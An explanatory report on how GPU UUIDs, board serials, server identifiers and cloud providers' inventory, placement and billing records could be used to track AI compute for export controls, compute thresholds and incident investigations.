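# Hardware identifiers such as GPU UUIDs and server IDs as a basis for tracking AI compute

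## Hardware identifiers and the questions they are asked to answer

A hardware identifier is a number or name that singles out one physical device, such as a chip, a circuit board or a server. Every machine in a data centre carries several, and data centre companies rely on them to keep inventory, assign work and bill customers. Researchers and governments now also look to these identifiers to track the computing power, or compute, used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced that it will require a class of cloud companies outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department.

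### The machines and the people who rent them

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but AI models need the same kind of arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the wider term AI accelerator, which also covers other designs such as Google's TPUs. A server is one complete computer in a data centre, with its own processors, memory and storage, and an AI server often holds eight GPUs. Servers that work together over a fast network form a cluster. According to the same 2024 paper, the clusters used for the most advanced models had thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators.

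Many AI developers rent these machines from cloud providers, which own or operate the servers and sell access to them over the internet. The largest providers, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds are providers that specialise in renting out GPUs for AI, and Nvidia's announcement concerns those outside the United States.

A customer rents an instance, which may be a whole server or a virtual machine, a simulated computer that uses part or all of a real one. The hypervisor, which is normally on the provider's side of the system, is the program that creates virtual machines and shares the real hardware among them. An instance can stop on one server and restart on another, so a customer who has had the same instance for a month may have used several physical machines. The customer whose work runs on the instance is the tenant. A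 workload is a particular piece of software running on a particular set of hardware, such as one training run. A deployment is a particular model, with its settings and operator, that is available for use on a set of machines, which may be one server or hundreds.

An invented case shows how these terms differ. A neocloud outside the United States owns a server with eight H200s, a type of Nvidia data-centre GPU. Customer A rents the whole server for two weeks, and the provider never looks into what A does with it. The provider bills A for 2,688 chip-hours (8 chips × 24 hours × 14 days), where a chip-hour is one chip allocated for one hour. When A leaves, the provider wipes the disks and customer B takes over the server. B downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published for anyone to copy) and serves it to the public. The eight chips have had the same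 owner and address throughout, but two tenants, and only the tenants know for certain what ran on them.

### Why governments and researchers want to track chips

Export control is the most pressing reason to track AI compute. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says these restrictions assume that someone can check the end user and end use after the sale and detect chips diverted through third countries, and that a barred company cannot get equivalent compute by renting it or pooling weaker chips. The controls themselves do not provide the means to ensure any of this.

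Knowing a chip's type does not establish whether it was exported legally either. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, moved certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Shortly before, President Trump had said that he would let Nvidia sell the H200, which is not its most advanced product, to "approved customers" in China, according to Newsday. One Chinese data centre could therefore hold a licensed H200 and another a smuggled one, and only each chip's history would distinguish them.

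Compute thresholds are a second reason. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties, once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also tied reporting duties to the amount of compute, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that these regimes rely on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check. Provider records of chip-hours could serve as at least a rough check. At a full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, customer A's two weeks come to around 10²² operations, a thousandth of the European threshold. To catch an undeclared training run, a regulator would have to add up the chip-hours of thousands of chips, possibly at several providers.

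Identifiers can also help investigate incidents. Heim and colleagues imagine an AI system that malfunctions and causes financial loss or physical harm. They divide the investigation into forensics, the search for the origin of the fault, and attribution, the search for the responsible party. If fraudsters use the model on the eight-GPU server and investigators trace the fraud to that machine, the provider's records point to B if the investigators have the right date, but to A if their clock is off by a day at the changeover.

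The idea that cloud providers should do this tracking comes mostly from a 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues. Two of them, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, had proposed in 2023 that providers check their customers' identities much as banks do. The 2024 paper expanded this proposal into four roles. As securers, providers protect models and data against theft and attack. As record keepers, they retain high-level information about who used how much of their infrastructure. As verifiers, they actively check things such as a customer's identity or the claim that a job is several small training runs rather than one large one. As enforcers, they limit or cut off customers who break the rules. The paper compares providers to airlines, which keep passenger records, verify identities and deny boarding.

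Hardware identifiers are mainly useful for record keeping. Heim and colleagues rate this use as highly feasible because providers already store such data for billing and for managing their machines. They are less confident about the scheme as a whole, writing that its success depends on adoption by many countries, since AI developers could otherwise move their work to places with weaker oversight. They also want providers to keep only essential data, to protect customers' privacy and trade secrets. A regulator who has only a provider's log must still trust that the provider recorded the data accurately.

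### Identifier, credential and record

Much confusion about tracking chips comes from conflating identifiers, credentials and records. A passport involves all three. Its number is an identifier, and anyone who has seen the page can repeat it. Many passports also contain a chip that can use a secret key to answer a challenge from border equipment. That answer is a credential, because a photocopy of the passport cannot produce it. The entry in the border agency's database that puts the passport at a certain airport on a certain day is a record.

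The most familiar identifier in the eight-GPU server is the GPU UUID, a long string that Nvidia's driver software reports for each GPU. Customer A can copy all eight UUIDs into a text file on the first day and still report them two years later, even if the chips have left the building or stopped working. A list of identifiers is therefore weak evidence that anyone has the chips on it.

To have a credential, a chip needs a device identity key, which is a secret signing key unique to that chip. The manufacturer certifies the matching public key. An auditor sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it, and the auditor checks the signature against the certificate. This procedure is part of attestation. If the key has stayed secret, a valid signature shows that the genuine chip took part in the exchange. It does not show where the chip was, because someone could have relayed the random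 number to another building, and it does not show who was renting the chip last month.

Establishing what happened last month requires records. The most important here is the placement record, a provider's log entry showing which instance ran on which server and GPUs, and when it started and stopped. Sales invoices and inspectors' notes from site visits are also records. A record's usefulness depends on whether its author had reason to lie, whether the clock was right, and how long the entry survived. A signature on a log entry can show who wrote it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it was accurate when written.

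Anyone can repeat an identifier, which is a weakness but also makes it useful for matching records. The manufacturer can write it in a sales ledger, the neocloud in an inventory and an inspector in a notebook, and someone else can compare the three. Without a common identifier, the ledger and the inventory would each list "eight H200s", and no one could tell whether they were the same eight.

### Four questions, each needing more than the one before

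The easiest question to answer is which chip this is. A technician replacing a faulty GPU only needs to read the identifier, since nobody has a motive to fake it. An auditor who suspects that the neocloud has sold its H200s and replaced them with other chips also needs the credential.

Locating the chip takes a further step. Some identifiers name a host or a position in a rack, but somebody has to record that information, and it can go out of date if the chip moves. Confirming the location requires a site visit or a measurement, usually of how long the chip takes to reply to servers at known places. Nvidia has announced that it will use both approaches. It will continue to check shipments at customers' sites alongside Fleet Intelligence, a tool it introduced in 2025 that covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The tool's stated purpose is to verify "identity and location", which extends to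 this second question but no further.

When the server passes from customer A to customer B, its eight identifiers and its address stay the same, so identifying the user requires a placement record and some knowledge of who the customer really is. This gap had large practical effects for several years. Companies with headquarters in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they apparently could rent time on them elsewhere, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes, and data centres went up in neighbouring countries to serve them. BIS had advised that providing computational capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and treats the agency's new position as a significant policy shift.

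The shift came in an interim final rule that BIS (2026) announced on 15 November 2026 and put into effect four days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre that gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in US export rules. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. Access through an intermediary counts, and so does capacity across linked data centres. The requirement can also apply to chips already in place if their use changes.

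That limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). About 94 eight-GPU servers would reach it. To tell whether a corporate family has crossed the limit, somebody has to add up all the servers it rents, under whatever names. GPU identifiers can prevent a chip from being counted twice, but they cannot show that two tenants have the same parent company. For that, the rule relies on records of the data centre's customer checks, which BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep. A data centre's refusal to give enough information is a red flag. The rule also requires monthly reports on certain exempt shipments to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. These reports list the parties, product, quantity and date, but National Law Review's list of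 the fields includes no serial number or other identifier for individual chips.

The hardest question is what the chip is running. This too now matters legally, because the same rule exempts access that a customer uses exclusively for a qualifying commercial recommender system, provided a filing is made with BIS. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference (running a finished model) using the kind of data they already collect. They judged that finer details, such as the code or data in a workload, were impossible to verify without looking directly at the customer's material, though special hardware protections might one day change that. In the invented case, the neocloud might guess from the pattern of activity that B is serving a model, but the model's name appears nowhere in the hardware. B can switch to another model in minutes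 without changing the eight UUIDs, the address or the name on the invoice.

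## The identifiers in a GPU server and where each comes from

The server with eight H200s carries dozens of hardware identifiers, because every company that makes a part of it numbers its own products. Nvidia numbers the GPUs, the server maker numbers the motherboard and the case, and other firms number the network cards and processors. Some of these identifiers belong to a single chip and stay with it permanently. Others belong to a circuit board, which a technician can replace, or to a slot, which can later hold a different device.

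Administrators read most GPU identifiers through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML), which Nvidia describes as an interface for monitoring and managing data-centre GPUs. The command-line tool nvidia-smi uses the same library.

### Identifiers of the GPU

The GPU UUID is a universally unique identifier, a standard type of 128-bit number usually written as 32 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and A to F) in five groups. Software can create a UUID by picking nearly all the digits at random, by combining the current time with a network address, or by putting fixed inputs through a hash function, a calculation that scrambles its input but always gives the same result for the same input. A sample printout for an Nvidia network switch includes a time-based UUID whose digits decode to 25 April 2024.

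Nvidia's driver writes a GPU's UUID as "GPU-" followed by 36 characters of digits and hyphens. The constants for Nvidia's Go programming tools on pkg.go.dev allow 41 characters for the whole text, including one to mark the end. Nvidia's *Device Queries* reference page describes the UUID as globally unique and immutable. All Nvidia products report one. The UUID does not match anything printed on the board, so a customs officer with a boxed H200 would have to install it in a working machine to read the UUID.

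Nvidia does not give the formula for the UUID there, but its notes on supported products narrow the possibilities. Boards since the Fermi generation of 2010 have a small memory, the InfoROM, that keeps information about the device when the power is off. Older products also report a UUID, which is their only identifier, so it probably does not come from an InfoROM. More likely, Nvidia's software calculates it by hashing a number fixed in the chip. If newer GPUs work the same way, a chip would keep its UUID after a driver reinstall or a move to a different board.

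NVML can report such a number directly. For GPUs from the Pascal generation (2016) onward, it returns a 64-bit per-device identifier, or PDI, according to Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026). That allows about 18 billion billion values, far more than Nvidia will need for its chips. The PDI identifies the chip, not the board around it.

The board serial number is more useful for inspecting a machine in person, because Nvidia says it matches the tag on the board. It has at most 29 letters and digits. An inspector can read it from the tag, a technician can query it through NVML, and a sales clerk can type it on an invoice. Software can read the serial number only on products with an InfoROM. This memory also records the total number of seconds the GPU's driver has been loaded, so the buyer of a supposedly new H200 can check whether someone has already used it.

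A serial number identifies a board, and a board can hold more than one GPU. Ecosyste.ms' *GPU and Chassis Serial Number Exporter (gpuid)* reproduces the documentation of a small open-source tool that collects serial numbers from GPU clusters. Its sample for a machine with eight H100s lists eight different 13-digit numbers. Its sample for a newer GB200 machine with four GPUs lists only two, because, the tool's developer explains, pairs of GPUs share a module. An auditor who counted serial numbers in a GB200 data centre would find only half the GPUs.

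Consumer graphics cards often have no serial number that software can read, though their UUID is still available. A user in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers* looked through nvidia-smi printouts online and found that GeForce cards, Nvidia's consumer line, always seemed to show "N/A" for the serial number. The user's own Quadro, a workstation card, did show one. This was one person's informal survey, but it fits the manual in Arch Linux's *nvidia-smi*, according to which the tool prints "N/A" for any information a device does not support. Several outside companies make GeForce cards, and the forum user doubted that Nvidia coordinates serial numbers among them.

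Several other numbers look like identities but only describe a position:

- The PCI address tells the computer where a device sits on its internal connections. It consists of a domain, a bus and a device number, as in 00000000:1B:00.0, and Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2021) gives the same format as the company's current software. If a technician replaces the GPU in that slot, the new GPU will normally take over the old one's address.
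- The index is the number from 0 to 7 that users type most often. Nvidia does not guarantee that GPUs keep the same order after a reboot and recommends finding them by PCI address or UUID. Other Nvidia software may also number the same GPUs differently.
- The module ID distinguishes the GPU modules on one baseboard, the large board that holds them. Every server of the same design can use the same set of module IDs.
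- The board ID sounds like a serial number, but it groups GPUs that connect through the same switch chip. It can change after a reboot.

Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H200, can also hold a host name that an administrator chooses. This label is for convenience and disappears when the GPU resets or the driver reloads.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in data-centre GPUs, also has identifiers for both models and individual cards. AMD's *Identifier Queries* includes functions for the device ID, revision, product code and vendor ID, all of which describe a model. Two cards of the same model and revision would normally return the same values. On cards that support them, AMD's software can also return a serial number and a 64-bit unique ID, which are the ones to use for telling two cards apart. Because a "device ID" may identify a model rather than an individual card, anyone comparing lists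 from different makers has to check which it is.

### Identifiers of the server

When a server starts, its firmware (the built-in software that runs before the operating system) prepares tables describing its hardware, following a standard called System Management BIOS (SMBIOS). The tables include a UUID for the server and serial numbers for its motherboard and chassis (the case and frame). On Linux, an administrator can read them with a program called dmidecode.

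The server maker normally writes these values at the factory, and their quality depends on the maker. Some cheap motherboards ship with a placeholder instead of a serial number, or with the same UUID as others of their model. When a technician replaces a broken motherboard, the new one has its own serial number, but the technician may copy the old server's UUID and chassis serial into it so that the inventory software still recognises the machine. The firmware UUID then identifies the server as a unit in the inventory, even though the original motherboard has been discarded.

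In SMBIOS, "baseboard" means the motherboard, which holds the main processors, while in NVML it means the board with the GPU modules. An eight-GPU server has both boards, with separate serial numbers, so anyone who merges inventories can confuse the two.

Most data-centre servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that stays on when the main one is off. The owner can use it to read serial numbers over a management network without using the server's operating system. Providers normally don't give tenants access to that network.

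Each network card has at least one 48-bit hardware address, called a MAC address. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) allocates blocks of addresses to manufacturers, which assign the individual addresses. The card stores its address permanently, but an operating system can use a different one, and hypervisors routinely generate addresses for virtual machines. InfiniBand, a fast type of network used in some clusters, has similar 64-bit identifiers called GUIDs.

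Many servers also have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a key pair called the endorsement key. The private key stays inside the TPM, and the public key can serve as an identifier. If the TPM is part of the motherboard, replacing the motherboard changes the key pair.

The processor ID in the SMBIOS tables encodes the processor's model and features, so thousands of processors share the same ID. Intel and AMD also give many server processors a unique number, called the protected processor inventory number. Only privileged software can read it, and only if the firmware allows it.

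The provider usually adds a host name such as "gpu-node-17". It is convenient for people, but the provider can give it to another machine at any time.

### Identifiers of the rack

NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. In the eight-GPU server it stays inside the case, but in larger systems it connects GPUs in many machines across a rack, forming an NVLink fabric. According to Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2024), each GPU can report its progress in registering with the fabric, the UUID of its cluster, and the ID of its clique, a group within the fabric. The cluster and clique IDs show which GPUs are currently working together, and administrators can change that arrangement.

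Blackwell and newer GPUs can also report their physical location. Nvidia's *nvmlPlatformInfo_v2_t* lists the chassis serial number, the slot number, the tray number (the position among the compute trays), the index of the machine within the slot, and an InfiniBand GUID. The slot and tray numbers can differ for the same GPU because only the slot number counts the rack's network switches.

Nvidia appears to use "chassis" here to mean the whole rack. The older version of the same structure, *nvmlPlatformInfo_v1_t*, has a "rack GUID" in place of the chassis serial number, and both fields take up 13 bytes on Blackwell. A sample listing in documentation reproduced by Ecosyste.ms fits this reading. It shows 34 machines sharing four chassis serial numbers, with seven to nine machines per number. If they are all GB200 machines, they contain 136 GPUs with 68 board serial numbers. A chassis serial number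 from SMBIOS usually identifies a single server, so an investigator who confused the two kinds could mistake a rack of machines for a single server.

The rack's serial number does not show which building the rack is in.

### Partitioned and virtual GPUs

One GPU can appear to software as several. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature, or MIG, divides a data-centre GPU into as many as seven slices, each with its own share of memory and processing units. A provider can rent each slice to a different tenant. Every slice has its own UUID, which Nvidia says is unique among both slices and whole GPUs. If the neocloud cut all eight H200s into seven slices each, the server would have 56 slice UUIDs as well as its eight GPU UUIDs. Anyone who counted every UUID as a separate chip would count 64 GPUs instead of eight.

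A slice UUID is also shorter-lived. Nvidia guarantees that it stays the same for the lifetime of the slice, which ends when an administrator deletes the slice or the machine reboots. The administrator then has to recreate the slices, and Nvidia does not say on its reference page whether a new slice of the same shape will get the old UUID. Anyone tracking slices over time has to record which GPU each one belongs to while the slice exists.

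The identifiers visible inside a virtual machine depend on how the hypervisor shares the GPU. With passthrough, the hypervisor gives one virtual machine the whole GPU, so Nvidia's driver in that machine communicates with the real chip and normally reads its real UUID and serial number. But the PCI address it reads is not the physical one, because the hypervisor creates a new layout of slots for the virtual machine.

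With Nvidia's virtual GPU software, or vGPU, the hypervisor instead presents a simulated GPU that uses part or all of a real one. The simulated device has its own UUID. On many Linux hosts, the administrator must supply a UUID when creating the device, and it can be random. The customer's virtual machine, or guest, may therefore see a well-formed GPU identifier that is not on any list of Nvidia's chips. Only the host can match it to the physical GPU. NVML also limits some other queries on such machines. For example, a guest with a vGPU cannot measure traffic on the PCI connection.

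### How far each identifier reaches

The table lists these identifiers. "Board swap" means that a technician replaces the part that carries the identifier. "Worldwide" means that the maker intends the number to be unique everywhere, though duplicates may still exist.

| Identifier | Who assigns it | Where it resides | What reads it | Unique within | After a reboot or driver reinstall | After a board swap or resale |
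|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU UUID | Nvidia | Probably derived from the chip | NVML, nvidia-smi | Worldwide | Same | Leaves with the old GPU; goes to the buyer with a sold one |
| Per-device identifier (PDI) | Nvidia | GPU chip | NVML | Worldwide | Same | As for the GPU UUID |
| GPU board serial | Board's maker | InfoROM and tag on the board | NVML, nvidia-smi, the eye | Worldwide; GPUs on one module can share it | Same | Stays with the board |
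| PCI address | Firmware and operating system | Worked out at start-up | NVML, nvidia-smi | One server or virtual machine | Usually the same if the hardware is | Stays with the slot |
| MIG slice UUID | Nvidia's software | Exists only with the slice | NVML, nvidia-smi | Worldwide | No guarantee once the slice has gone | No lasting value |
| vGPU UUID | Host's software or administrator | Host's settings | NVML in the guest; host tools | Worldwide if well chosen | Depends on the host | No lasting value |
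| Firmware (SMBIOS) UUID | Server maker | Motherboard firmware | dmidecode, management controller | Worldwide, with known duplicates | Same | Changes unless a technician copies it; goes with a sold server |
| Motherboard serial | Board's maker | Motherboard firmware and label | dmidecode, management controller | Maker's products | Same | Changes with the motherboard |
| Server chassis serial | Server maker | Firmware and label on the case | dmidecode, management controller | Maker's products | Same | Label stays with the case; a technician may have to re-enter the software copy |
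| Network-card address | Card maker, from an IEEE block | Network card | Operating system | Worldwide | Permanent address stays; a software substitute may not | Stays with the card |
| TPM endorsement key | TPM maker | TPM | TPM software | Worldwide | Same | Stays with the TPM |
| Processor inventory number | Intel or AMD | Processor | Privileged software | Maker's processors | Same | Stays with the processor |
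| NVLink cluster UUID and clique ID | Fabric management software | Fabric settings | NVML | Cluster UUID: worldwide; clique ID: one fabric | Same unless the fabric changes | A moved GPU joins a new fabric |
| Rack ("chassis") serial on Blackwell | System maker | Rack hardware | NVML | Worldwide | Same | Stays with the rack; a moved GPU reports the new one |
| Host name | Provider | Software settings | Operating system | Provider's network, at best | Same unless someone changes it | Provider can reuse it |

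The identifiers that last longest are also the hardest to read from outside the machine. The PDI stays with the chip through every repair and sale but is not printed on any label. A chassis serial is easy to read by eye, but it stays the same even if someone removes all eight GPUs. To stay accurate after repairs, an inventory therefore needs at least one identifier for the GPU and one for the server, along with the date someone saw them together.

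### What the owner and the tenants would see

The neocloud can read nearly every identifier in the example server. NVML provides eight GPU UUIDs, eight PDIs, eight board serials and eight PCI addresses. The firmware and the management controller provide the server's UUID and the serials of the motherboard and chassis. The neocloud can also read the addresses of the network cards, the public half of the TPM's key and, if the firmware allows it, an inventory number for each main processor. Its staff can open the case and compare the tags on the GPU modules with the numbers the software reports. The server's GPUs cannot report a rack serial, because the H200 predates Blackwell.

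Suppose customer A rents the server as a bare machine, without a hypervisor. With administrator rights, A can read the same list, except for what only the management controller shows. Customer B later rents the same server as a virtual machine with all eight GPUs in passthrough. B sees the same eight GPU UUIDs and board serials. The PCI addresses are different, and so are the firmware UUID and network addresses, which the hypervisor generated. If B's machine has a TPM, it is probably a virtual one with a key from the provider.

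Cluster operators already use this overlap. The tool on Ecosyste.ms collects GPU serial numbers because rented instances move between physical servers, and its documentation includes a database query for finding GPUs that have appeared in more than one machine. If A and B compared their records in the same way, they could discover that they had used the same hardware, but not who owned it or where it was.

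B would be in a weaker position if its GPUs were virtual. The UUIDs would belong to simulated devices, and the identifiers B sees might not match any in the neocloud's list of parts. An investigator with a copy of B's files would have to ask the neocloud which physical GPUs those UUIDs corresponded to on the day in question.

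## What cloud providers record and how it links a chip to a customer

To answer that investigator, the neocloud would have to consult several records, because providers do not normally keep a single record linking a GPU to a company. The neocloud's hardware staff keep a list of parts, its scheduling software tracks which instance is on which server, and its finance department knows who pays for the instance. These records come from different software, so someone can join two of them only if both contain the same identifier.

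### From the chip to the customer's name

The chain starts with the asset inventory, which the provider keeps for repairs, warranty claims and accounting. The entry for the example server might list its chassis serial number, its place in the rack and the board serials of its eight GPUs. If it also lists the GPU UUIDs, a technician can trace a UUID in a log file to a particular server.

A provider can look up the server ID in its placement record to find the instance ID. It needs this record to avoid giving the same GPU to two customers and to know whom to warn when a server is failing. The instance ID also appears in the usage record, which shows how long each instance ran and for which account. The account ID can be matched to an invoice, and the contract behind the invoice should name a legal entity.

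| Record | Why the provider keeps it | What you look up | What you find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | Repairs, warranties, accounting | GPU UUID or board serial, and the date | Server ID |
| Placement record | Allocating hardware, handling faults | Server ID and the time | Instance ID |
| Usage record | Metering | Instance ID | Account ID |
| Invoice | Getting paid | Account ID | Paying customer |
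| Contract and identity checks | Credit risk, legal duties | Paying customer | Legal entity, sometimes its owners |

Outsiders can see much of the later part of this chain, because providers report it to their customers. AWS's detailed cost reports, for instance, can list each instance's ID, the account that used it and the account that pays. The two accounts often differ, since a large company may have hundreds of accounts and one bill.

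The asset inventory and the placement record are internal, so outsiders can only infer what is in them. AWS warns customers when it plans to retire the hardware under a particular instance, which it could not do without knowing which instances are on which servers. This does not show whether AWS keeps old placements, or for how long, or whether a provider's log identifies individual GPUs. If an instance takes up the whole server, the server ID and a good inventory are enough to identify its GPUs. If it takes one GPU out of eight, the host's software has to pick a specific one, but the long-term log may record only "one H200".

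### What providers already collect

Besides the data they need for billing and managing their machines, cloud providers often collect information to market, analyse and optimise their services and to meet legal obligations, according to Heim and colleagues. Drawing on their work, Ansari lists the data that would be useful to a regulator: hardware configuration, chip-hours consumed, accelerator types, the layout of the network between GPUs, power draw and network bandwidth use.

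More providers probably hold some of these data than others. Any provider that charges by the hour must know which type of chip a customer used and for how many hours. Power and network figures come from monitoring equipment, and a small neocloud might measure power only for a whole rack or building and so be unable to divide the figure among tenants.

Nothing on that list is a hardware identifier, so a regulator could learn that customer A used 2,688 chip-hours on H200s without learning which H200s they were. The billing data is enough to estimate the size of a training run. To check whether any of those H200s was smuggled, or whether the provider reported the same chip under two customers, the regulator would also need the provider's inventory and placement record.

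Heim and colleagues report that providers typically keep records for as long as regulations or their own business needs require. Where no regulation applies, a provider can delete a placement record once it is no longer useful for running the data centre. Heim and colleagues propose legislation to require retention, partly because developers who break the law may not keep adequate records of their own. Under their proposal, regulators could get high-level figures on request, while detailed data would stay confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings required it.

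Ansari rates provider metadata and billing records as "currently deployable", the highest of four grades of readiness, which means that working prototypes or production systems exist. The main weakness is completeness. Each provider sees only its own machines, and nobody's billing records cover a company that runs its own data centre. (Adding up one customer's use across several providers is a separate problem, which the section on chip registries takes up.)

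A provider may also use its chips itself. Several hyperscalers develop AI models, and an internal team may get servers without a contract or an invoice. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not be able to escape the rules by classifying its usage as internal. The provider would therefore have to record its own research team as a named customer, with an account and metered hours.

### What a tenant can find out about its machine

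A tenant knows its own instance and account but usually not which server the instance runs on. The instance can get some information about itself by querying the metadata service, a small web service. The large US providers also supply a signed statement that an instance can show to other software as proof of where it comes from.

AWS's version is the instance identity document, which lists the account, instance, instance type, region and availability zone (one or more data centres within a region). Anyone with AWS's public certificate can check the signature. The document doesn't include a new random value for each check, so a person who copies it can present it again after the instance no longer exists. Google's identity token is harder to reuse because it specifies its intended recipient and expires. Azure lets the requester add its own random number to the signed document.

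Customers who train large models also want to know which of their instances are close together on the network, because nearby GPUs can exchange data faster. Providers therefore reveal some of the physical layout, though often in disguised form. AWS gives customers labels for the network equipment above an instance but hashes them separately for each account, so two customers on the same equipment get different labels.

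| Provider | Signed statement | What it names | Clues to the physical machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Instance identity document | Account, instance, type, region, zone | Hashed network labels for some instance types; a host ID if the customer rents a dedicated host |
| Google Cloud | Identity token | Project, instance, zone | Labels for cluster, block and host on some machine types |
| Azure | Attested document | Subscription, virtual machine | A host name that the hypervisor passes to the guest |
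| Oracle | Instance certificate | Tenancy, compartment, instance | Labels for the host, rack and network block on some machine types |

Providers sometimes add or withdraw such fields, so an auditor should check the current documentation before relying on one. None of these signed statements identifies a GPU. They can establish that an instance belonged to a certain account in a certain region, if the auditor trusts the provider. To link that instance to a chip, the auditor needs the provider's placement record.

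The hashed labels also hide less of a provider's physical layout than they seem to, because tenants with direct access to the GPUs can still compare UUIDs, which Nvidia's driver reports unhashed. A provider that wants to hide its layout has to consider the chips' identifiers as well as its own labels.

### How schedulers and monitoring tools connect GPUs to jobs

A tenant with many GPUs usually has a scheduler, a program that decides which job runs where. Its records can add to the provider's by linking an instance to a particular job and the employee who started it. The two most common schedulers for AI work differ in how well they record individual GPUs.

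Kubernetes runs software in containers, which package a program with the files it needs, and schedules them in small groups called pods. With the older and still common method, the user specifies how many GPUs a pod needs, and the central scheduler chooses a server that has enough free. A local agent on that server then assigns specific GPUs, usually by UUID, using an Nvidia plugin. The central records show, for example, that the pod had two GPUs on a certain server. Only the local agent records which two, and it doesn't need to keep that record after the pod has finished. A newer method, dynamic resource allocation, lists the chosen devices in the central records while the allocation lasts.

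Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, has an accounting database that stores each job's number, user, servers, start and end times, and number of GPUs. While a job is running, an administrator can also see the index of each GPU, such as 0 or 3. Slurm does not normally store the UUIDs, so a site that wants them has to add a short script to record them whenever a job starts. Without the script, an investigator would have to work back from the index, which can refer to a different GPU after a reboot or a repair.

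Nvidia's DCGM exporter fills part of this gap. It publishes measurements such as temperature, power and how busy the GPU is, taken from Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager, for a monitoring system to collect. Each measurement is labeled with the GPU's UUID, index, model and host name. On a Kubernetes cluster, the exporter can query the local agent to find which pod has which GPU, and add the names of the pod and container. On a Slurm cluster, it can add the job number if the site's own script writes that number to a file the exporter reads.

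By default the exporter takes a measurement every 30 seconds, so its output is a placement record showing which GPU was working for which pod at each measurement. Engineers set up the exporter to find slow or overheating GPUs, but its output is probably the best routine evidence of which chip a job used.

Whoever runs the cluster holds that evidence. If the neocloud offers a managed Kubernetes service, it may have the labels itself. If customer A rents bare machines and installs Slurm, the labels are in A's files, and A can delete them. A also picks the names, and a pod called "test-7" could be running anything. The later section on deployments covers what a job actually computed.

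### Working out who had a GPU at a given minute

Suppose the neocloud has put dates and times on all its records. Police investigating a fraud find a spreadsheet of GPU measurements on a suspect's laptop. One row has a GPU UUID ending in b70c, a high level of activity and the time 16:30 on 15 March. They ask the neocloud who had that GPU. Its invented records look like this, with all times in coordinated universal time (UTC):

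| Record | Entry | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Server N17, position 3: GPU ending 4e21 | 12 January, 10:00 | 20 February, 14:10 |
| Inventory | Server N17, position 3: GPU ending b70c | 20 February, 16:30 | Still there |
| Placement | Instance 501 on N17, all eight GPUs | 1 March, 09:00 | 15 March, 09:00 |
| Placement | Disk wipe on N17 | 15 March, 09:00 | 15 March, 09:40 |
| Placement | Instance 622 on N17, all eight GPUs | 15 March, 09:40 | Still there |
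| Usage | Instance 501: account 88 | 1 March, 09:00 | 15 March, 09:00 |
| Usage | Instance 622: account 91 | 15 March, 09:40 | Still running |

The inventory lists the GPU in server N17 on 15 March. At 16:30 that day, the server was running instance 622, which belongs to account 91. The invoices for account 91 go to customer B.

That answer is wrong if the laptop was set to Singapore time, which is eight hours ahead of UTC. In that case, the measurement was taken at 08:30 UTC, when instance 501 was on the server, so the customer was A. The neocloud's records are accurate either way, and the mistake would come from a spreadsheet that did not state its time zone.

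Smaller clock errors matter only near a changeover. A placement includes its start time but not its end time, so 09:00 exactly belongs to the disk wipe and no minute has two holders. If the clocks could disagree by up to two minutes, it is uncertain who had the GPU between 08:58 and 09:02. The 40 minutes of cleaning separate the two tenants by enough time that such a small error can't cause one to be mistaken for the other.

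The inventory also needs dates, because repairs like the one on 20 February change which chip is in a server. If the police had asked which chip was GPU 3 in server N17 on 10 February, the correct answer would have been the one ending in 4e21. Many inventories store only the current contents of each machine, and after the repair they would have returned b70c, which on 10 February was in a box or in another server.

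Even with better clocks, the records would show only which customer's instance the provider had assigned the GPU to. If A had shared the server among 20 employees, only A's Slurm records could show whose job was on that GPU at 08:30. In a fraud case, police more often start from a network address in a bank's log, which the provider could have traced to the instance without any GPU identifier. The UUID is most useful when the evidence comes from the hardware or its monitoring software.

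### Where the chain breaks

In a bare-metal rental, the provider gives the customer the whole machine and runs no hypervisor on it. The placement record is simple because each server has one tenant. But the provider has no software on the machine while the customer uses it, so it cannot readily see how the customer divides up the GPUs. In colocation, the customer owns the servers and rents only space, power and cooling. The data centre company may never have recorded a GPU serial number, and its records may cover only the customer's cage and power bill.

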